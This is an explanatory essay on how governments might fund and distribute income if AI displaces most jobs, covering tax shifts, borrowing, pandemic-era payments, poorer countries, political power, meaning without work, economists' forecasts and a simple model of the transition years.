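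Tabarrok suggests replacing some taxes on wages with a consumption tax. He assumes that workers' share of consumption roughly matches their share of income. If both shares are 45 per cent, workers pay only 45 cents of each dollar of tax the government moves from wages to consumption, and gain the other 55. Moving taxes worth 5 per cent of GDP would help workers by 2.75 per cent of GDP without raising total tax. People without a wage would be worse off, because they would pay more in the shops and gain nothing from a lower payroll tax, so they would also need cash.

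Governments could also tax AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or the amount of text models process. Such a tax would fall on the technology that is displacing people and could slow its adoption while they adjust. But it would raise the price of useful services such as medical advice, and companies can move their data centres to a country without the tax.

Taxing AI companies' profits might not raise enough at first to compensate displaced workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist's profits initially grow more slowly than the losses of the workers its AI replaces, so the government also has to tax workers who gain from AI, such as the engineers who build it. Later, a profit tax is enough to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living. Giving them an equal share of the gains, even in a competitive market, requires a tax on the winners that keeps rising as AI improves.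 The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so it understates the cost of taxing engineers.

### Getting money to people in time

Suppose a government taxes wages at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. The economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers, so the government collects $21. AI then raises output to $110 but halves labour's share to 30 per cent, and revenue falls to $19.80. Workers have lost $27 of pay, and replacing half of that would take about two-thirds of all revenue. If wages disappeared, output would have to reach $140 for revenue to return to $21. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn about this combination of a shrinking tax base and a growing need for redistribution.

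Slower change would strain public finances less. In the mildest scenario by Dynan and colleagues, federal debt rises from 101 to about 136 per cent of GDP over thirty years, compared with 175 per cent without the extra growth from AI. Much of that improvement might not last, because 30 of the 39 percentage points come from non-interest federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Voters might not accept pensions and public services that fell so far behind other people's incomes.

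Even if AI eventually makes everyone rich, there would be less wealth available to replace wages if the collapse that Chace describes came quickly. With growth of 10 per cent a year, Tabarrok's formula puts the cost of fully replacing wages at 48 per cent of GDP if they disappeared by year three, 28 per cent in year ten and 13 per cent in year twenty.

Governments could borrow to fill the gap. Suppose a country with debt of 100 per cent of GDP borrows another 10 per cent of its initial GDP each year for five years. If the economy doubles in size over that time, the debt falls to 75 per cent of GDP, leaving aside interest and other borrowing. If it grows by only 15 per cent, the debt rises to 130 per cent. Lenders who doubted the boom would demand higher interest when the government most needed the money. A recession would make borrowing harder still. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming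 Labor Transition* cites research that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession.

The pandemic is the best test of how quickly governments can replace wages. In March 2020 Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first ones reached bank accounts within three weeks. Unemployment benefits rose to about 2.5 per cent of American GDP that year, which Tabarrok takes as evidence that governments can expand support rapidly. But delivery was often poor. Anthropic's framework describes state computer systems that couldn't handle the number of claims, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid billions of dollars improperly.

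In three rounds of direct payments during the pandemic, the US government gave most adults a total of $3,200, less than three months of a basic income of $15,000 a year. The payments cost over $800 billion, about 4 per cent of a year's GDP. Annual inflation then rose to 9.1 per cent in June 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this came from government payments and how much from shortages and expensive energy. The risk of inflation from a basic income would be lower if AI were already producing more goods when the payments began.

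Anthropic proposes different responses at different levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, governments would set up capital accounts, wage insurance and better training. At about 10 per cent, they would extend unemployment benefits automatically, and might use regulation to slow job losses. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, benefits would move towards the same amount for everyone, because it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner for years. The plan would work badly if many jobs disappeared quickly, since the unemployment rate might pass all these levels before a legislature could act.

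### Countries without a major AI company

Most governments could not tax or nationalise a leading AI company, because none is headquartered there. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht, a policy researcher, says that most countries without their own frontier models will by default bear the risks of AI while getting few of the benefits.

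Suppose firms in a country replace $30 billion of wages with $10 billion of foreign AI services. The firms save $20 billion, but the other $10 billion goes abroad, so national income falls by $10 billion unless the displaced workers find other work. If the government had been taxing those wages at 25 per cent, it loses $7.5 billion in revenue. A 20 per cent tax on both the AI services and the firms' savings would raise only $6 billion.

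Countries that export office work could lose more. Call centres and similar services employ about 1.8 million people in the Philippines and bring in roughly 8 per cent of its GDP. If American customers switched to AI, the savings would go to those customers, and the Philippine government could not tax them. Many people would also have no safety net. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 per cent of the world's population has any form of social protection.

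Poorer countries would still gain from cheap AI. A village without a doctor could get good medical advice for the price of a phone connection, and firms could run open models on local computers instead of paying a foreign company. A country with savings could also buy shares in AI companies abroad, as Norway's fund does, but the countries that most need the dividends have little money to invest.

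Direct transfers to poor countries could be very effective. If the American economy tripled, 1 per cent of its GDP would be about $960 billion. Divided among the roughly 700 million people in the world's poorest countries, that would be nearly $1,400 each, more than the average income there today. But rich countries gave only about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, and voters who had just lost their own wages seem unlikely to become more generous to foreigners. Korinek thinks the problem of distributing income without work is most severe at the global level.

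### Whether people would keep their political power

Strikes work because employers need the strikers' labour. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives ordinary citizens some influence even between elections. *Forging a new AGI social contract* describes the modern social contract as one in which citizens contribute labour and taxes in exchange for protection and economic security. If machines supplied the labour and a few companies paid the taxes, citizens would have much less to withhold.

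Researchers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence. Companies, governments and armies stop needing people and so give less and less weight to what they want, even if no machine seizes power. The "intelligence curse" is a related idea that compares AI to oil. A ruler who gets his revenue from oil has little reason to educate his subjects or listen to them, and a government that gets its revenue from AI might be in the same position.

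Trammell and Ho relate the argument to the history of democracy, which spread after the Industrial Revolution. Factories needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities, and literacy and proximity also made it easier for workers to organise. If those conditions helped create democracy and the welfare state, losing them might eventually undo both.

They also reply that rich countries already transfer a lot of money to old, disabled and destitute people, whose labour employers do not value much. Rich taxpayers could continue to enforce the rules on one another, as they do now by funding the courts that punish tax evasion. These transfers are good evidence that people need not be productive to receive support, but weaker evidence about a world where nobody is productive, because today's pensioners have working children and today's workers expect to receive pensions themselves.

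Oil states show that money can keep flowing to people without much power, and that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are in place before it arrives. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously while giving them little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

Wider ownership would give people another source of influence. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistribute. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 10 per cent a year. If one reinvests everything and the other spends enough that its fortune grows by only 6 per cent, the first will be over six times as rich after 50 years. *Dos Capital* replies that this forecast depends on many assumptions, including that governments will respect unlimited private property indefinitely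 and that people will still control the machines they own.

Shares would not help much if the people running the companies ignored small shareholders. Trammell and Ho therefore consider giving citizens "kill switches" that could shut down particular machines, much as strikers withhold their labour. They present this partly to illustrate how far control could go, and they acknowledge that putting such switches into critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous, since a few angry people might cut off a city's water.

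AI companies have proposed sharing the gains, but *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that this is unlikely to be enough, because powerful groups usually agree to social contracts under pressure from the people affected. If so, the best time to secure ownership or legal rights is while employers still need workers, even though such measures seem least urgent then.

### Purpose without jobs

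Chace thinks income is a much bigger problem than meaning. He cites Gallup surveys in which only about 15 per cent of people are engaged by their jobs, and notes that most people find meaning in family, friends and hobbies. But Gallup's figure for American employees is about twice as high, and workers who aren't engaged may still value their colleagues and routine.

Retirees and aristocrats show that people can live well without jobs. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, quoted by Dynan and colleagues, thinks people may need to learn from the English gentleman, who lived respectably without working. Neither group's situation is much like losing a job at 35. Aristocrats had wealth and a secure social position, and most retirees expected to stop working and have friends who are also retired.

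Unemployment often harms people in ways that money does not repair. In an experiment in a refugee camp, paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. A camp offers few other ways to spend the day, so the effect might be smaller in a rich city with clubs, colleges and sports grounds.

Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from other people's expectations. German researchers found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job felt about the same as before. Retirement gave the unemployed a more acceptable reason for not having a job, even though it brought them no work or colleagues. The stigma of unemployment might fade if nearly everyone were out of work, but the first people to lose their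 jobs would face it while most of their friends were still working.

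## What experts forecast, and why few have worked through the path

Most economists expect AI to take far fewer jobs than Chace expects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

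Respondents made forecasts for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The rapid scenario is fairly close to the economic singularity, except that people are still better at some tasks. It describes what AI could do, not how much employers would use it.

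On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The table shows the median forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62 per cent in February 2026.

| Group | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress | Annual GDP growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress |
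|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the 7-point fall in participation that the economists forecast, or about 10 million lost jobs. They got this figure by comparing the slow and rapid scenarios. The economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 per cent even if AI progress is slow, for reasons such as ageing, so rapid progress accounts for the other 4.2 points. That is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down.

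This may understate AI's effect, because AI could improve a lot between 2030 and 2050 even in the slow scenario. The US Congressional Budget Office projects labour force participation of about 62.2 per cent in 2050. The rapid scenario has about 19 million fewer people in the labour force than that projection.

The economists were also very unsure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives their 10th to 90th percentile range for participation after rapid progress as 45.5 to 61 per cent. The typical economist therefore saw a one-in-ten chance that participation would fall below 45.5 per cent. At that level, the labour force would have about 45 million fewer people than at today's rate, though most of today's workers would still be working or looking for work.

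If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected unemployment of only 6 per cent in 2050, which implies that most people who lost their jobs would stop looking for another. They expected labour's share of income to fall from 55 to 45 per cent and the richest tenth of households to own 80 per cent of all wealth, up from 71. But they expected median household income to be $100,000, higher than the $93,000 in their overall forecast.

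One of their forecasts is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers by 2030. They expected white-collar workers to make up about 20 per cent of the labour force in 2050, as they do now. The most common explanation for modest forecasts was slow adoption. Economists pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations and trade wars.

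About 3 per cent of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues think this may have pulled forecasts closer to that data.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast it will improve. Karger and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They split the variance in economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are, into four parts. For participation in 2050, the parts were:

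| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given level of AI | 57% |
| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 40% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about how fast AI will improve | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how fast AI will improve | 0.2% |

This result partly reflects how little the economists expect AI to change participation. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 25 per cent, but both expect participation of 55 per cent if it happens and 59 per cent otherwise. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.8 percentage points. If both instead expected rapid progress to reduce participation to 10 per cent, their forecasts would differ by almost 10 points.

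Some respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than it described. Karger and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the disagreement.

### What economists and the public want governments to do

The survey also asked which policies governments should adopt.

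| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, worth up to $25,000 a year | 72% | 79% |
| Larger and longer unemployment benefits | 62% | 64% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month | 37% | 48% |
| A guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 14% | 57% |

Economists opposed the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise labour force participation more than any other policy, so they must have had other reasons. They expected a basic income to lower participation by 2 percentage points. They expected retraining, the policy they favoured most, to raise it by only 1 point by 2030 if AI progress were rapid.

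Karger and colleagues did not ask which policies people would support if AI progressed rapidly. Retraining makes sense in the slower scenarios that economists thought more likely, but several of them wrote that AI might advance faster than people could retrain. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends measures useful in a range of scenarios, such as collecting better data and testing wage insurance and training programmes.

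### AI company leaders and the record of recent forecasts

Leaders of AI companies expect much larger effects, and sooner. Amodei suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years, whereas the economists expected 6 per cent in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that AI would replace 80 per cent of jobs by 2030, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he had so far seen no significant impact on the American labour market (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs to about 2030.

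Chace's guess of 2040 is more cautious than Khosla's but still far from the economists' forecasts, and closer to those of AI researchers. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. If both the researchers and the economists are right, well over half of adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, three years after AI became better than people at every task.

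Recent AI progress suggests that the researchers' date may be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted in six months usually took six to 18 months.

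Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about what AI can do. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to such a problem in September 2026. His comparison covers only a few economic quantities:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
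| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Forecasters therefore underestimated AI's abilities and sales but have so far been right about jobs. Revenue of $100 billion is a lot for two young companies, but it is only about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI to reach a given level of ability sooner than most forecasters think. They are much weaker evidence of how many jobs would then disappear, the question that divided the economists in the survey.

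### Three economists debate a jobs apocalypse

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal held a debate between David Autor, Anton Korinek and Martha Gimbel on whether an AI jobs apocalypse was coming. Autor said that technology replaces some work, makes other work more valuable and creates new kinds of expertise. He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value", according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*.

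Korinek is much more worried. The Carnegie Endowment quotes his view that if companies succeed in building AGI, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually rewards workers. Carnegie places him with Amodei among "the alarmed", who expect capable AI soon and doubt that enough new jobs will appear, and Autor among "the excited", who have more faith in new jobs. A third group, "the patient", includes Acemoglu and Narayanan and expects AI to take longer to become reliable at many work tasks.

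Autor and Korinek could both be right. Korinek's claim is about what happens if machines can do everything, while Autor predicts that people will keep some valuable skills. They would have to disagree only if machines matched people's judgment and empathy and Autor still expected employers or customers to pay people for those skills.

Gimbel co-wrote the Yale Budget Lab study that found the mix of occupations had stayed stable after ChatGPT's release. She is more interested in the transition than in where the economy ends up. In the Oman Observer's article, she says the pressing question about the technological shock is "how painful is it going to be?" A transition can be very painful without ending in an economic singularity. If five million people lose their jobs and take three years to find others, they may lose their homes even if total employment recovers.

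The newspaper also asked a panel of 16 economists for forecasts. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, reports that all of them expected AI to raise productivity, while five expected a net loss of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. The five included Acemoglu, Restrepo and Chandar himself, though Chandar does not expect a "jobs bloodbath". An economist can expect AI to destroy jobs without expecting it to be revolutionary. Acemoglu, for example, estimates that it will raise productivity by only about 0.55 per cent over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

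### How much economists have studied

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter saying that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and cause large-scale job losses. The letter said the change could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Chace complains that most economists have until recently denied that the economic singularity is possible, which is now out of date, and that the world has no plan for it.

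Signing the letter did not mean predicting mass joblessness. According to Axios, Acemoglu signed it despite his low estimate of AI's benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab that organised it, said a month later that an AI "job apocalypse" was unlikely (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). The letter was four sentences long, and Fortune (2026) described it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions.

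Economists have also done more detailed work. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026) collects sixteen studies for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American research organisation. The studies include Restrepo's model of an economy after AGI. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, has held workshops on economic scenarios.

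Chace has a stronger case if he means that few people have followed the transition from beginning to end. Restrepo's model is mainly about wages and growth. The Anthropic Institute's model stops in 2030 and leaves out government responses, and the DeepMind Institute's review compares policies without following a country through a collapse in employment. Chace's own story has the same gap. In it, a year after the collapse, countries have tried various ways of distributing resources, some of which have failed. He lists the problems they faced but does not explain how the successful countries solved them.

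### Why few have followed the whole path

Earlier predictions of mass unemployment failed, so economists distrust new ones. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* traces the fear back to 1589, when Queen Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine. In the survey, many economists cited historical trends as a reason for their modest forecasts. But past failures are a poor reason to ignore a new prediction. If ten similar predictions have all failed, a simple statistical rule, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next one a one in twelve chance of being right. AI might also do more kinds of work than earlier machines, so the true chance could be higher.

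Economists also lack data on an event that has not begun. Chace compares this to the lack of data on international air travel in 1908. Missing data can explain why economists have published few empirical studies, but not why they have published few scenarios. Regulators routinely test how banks would cope with recessions that have not happened, and climate economists estimate the damage from temperatures nobody has yet experienced.

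Another possible reason is that many standard models assume a stable labour share. A common formula for output is:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.4

In a competitive economy described by this formula, workers receive 60 per cent of income however good the machines get. An economist who used it and counted machines only as capital could never find that labour's share had collapsed. This probably delayed work on the subject, but it can't explain much of the neglect today, because Acemoglu, Restrepo, Korinek and others have spent years building models in which machines take over tasks and labour's share can fall. The economists in the survey also expected labour's share to fall by about 10 percentage points after rapid progress.

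Doubt that AGI is near explains more, since a researcher who thinks machines won't match people for a century has little reason to plan for the consequences. But the economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance, which is high enough to justify a lot of research. Timing also isn't their only doubt, because they expected fairly modest effects even if rapid progress happened.

There is less evidence that economists avoid the subject to protect their careers. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in October 2026 that he would now choose current AI systems over 20 of its staff, "somewhat regretfully and sadly". In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says the reaction was generally negative, even from friends and former colleagues, and worries about "unrealistic denials". A young economist without tenure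 might well decide to keep quiet after seeing that reaction. But Furman also blames himself for choosing a provocative example, and his critics may have thought he was wrong. The incentives are also changing, now that Nobel laureates sign letters about AI and AI companies hire economists to study it.

The most convincing explanation for the remaining gap is that the problem spans several fields. Engineers study what machines will be able to do, economists study what that would do to wages, and political scientists study whether a government would tax the owners. Karger and colleagues say that progress on policy is difficult because researchers still disagree about the first two questions. The answers also affect one another. If unemployment rises quickly, voters may demand a tax on AI, which could slow automation and so change how many people lose their jobs. Economists and political scientists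 will miss this effect if they treat each other's subject as fixed.

### The years before a new system works

Researchers have barely modelled the years between mass job losses and a working system for distributing income. Suppose a million people lose their jobs each month and find no others. Unemployment benefits last six months, as they do in most American states, and the government takes two years to start paying a basic income. By then, 24 million people have lost their jobs and 18 million of them have run out of benefits.

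| What changes | People without wages or benefits when the basic income starts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 million |
| Benefits last a year | 12 million |
| Job losses happen half as fast | 9 million |
| The basic income starts after one year | 6 million |

In this example, halving the government's delay helps more than halving the speed of job losses. A government could shorten the delay by passing the law and building the payment system before it needs them.

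The assumption that nobody finds another job is crucial. Tabarrok told Fortune that about 4.8 million American jobs disappear every month and about 5 million appear. Losing another million a month would raise losses by only about a fifth, and the economy might absorb that if employers kept creating jobs. A useful model would therefore have to predict how many new jobs appear for people, which is much harder than counting the tasks machines can do.

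A model of the transition would also have to follow the people who run out of money. They might sell their shares, move in with relatives or stop paying their mortgages, and each choice affects other people. State governments would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help. Because most states must balance their budgets, they might lay off teachers and nurses whom machines could not yet replace. Economists have studied many of these effects separately, but hardly anyone has combined them in one model with a government that can act too late or choose the wrong policy.

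Researchers could study the transition before anyone knows when, or whether, the economic singularity will come. They could use the unemployment path from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario to work out, month by month, when each group's benefits would run out, which states would run short of money, and when Congress would have to act to prevent it.
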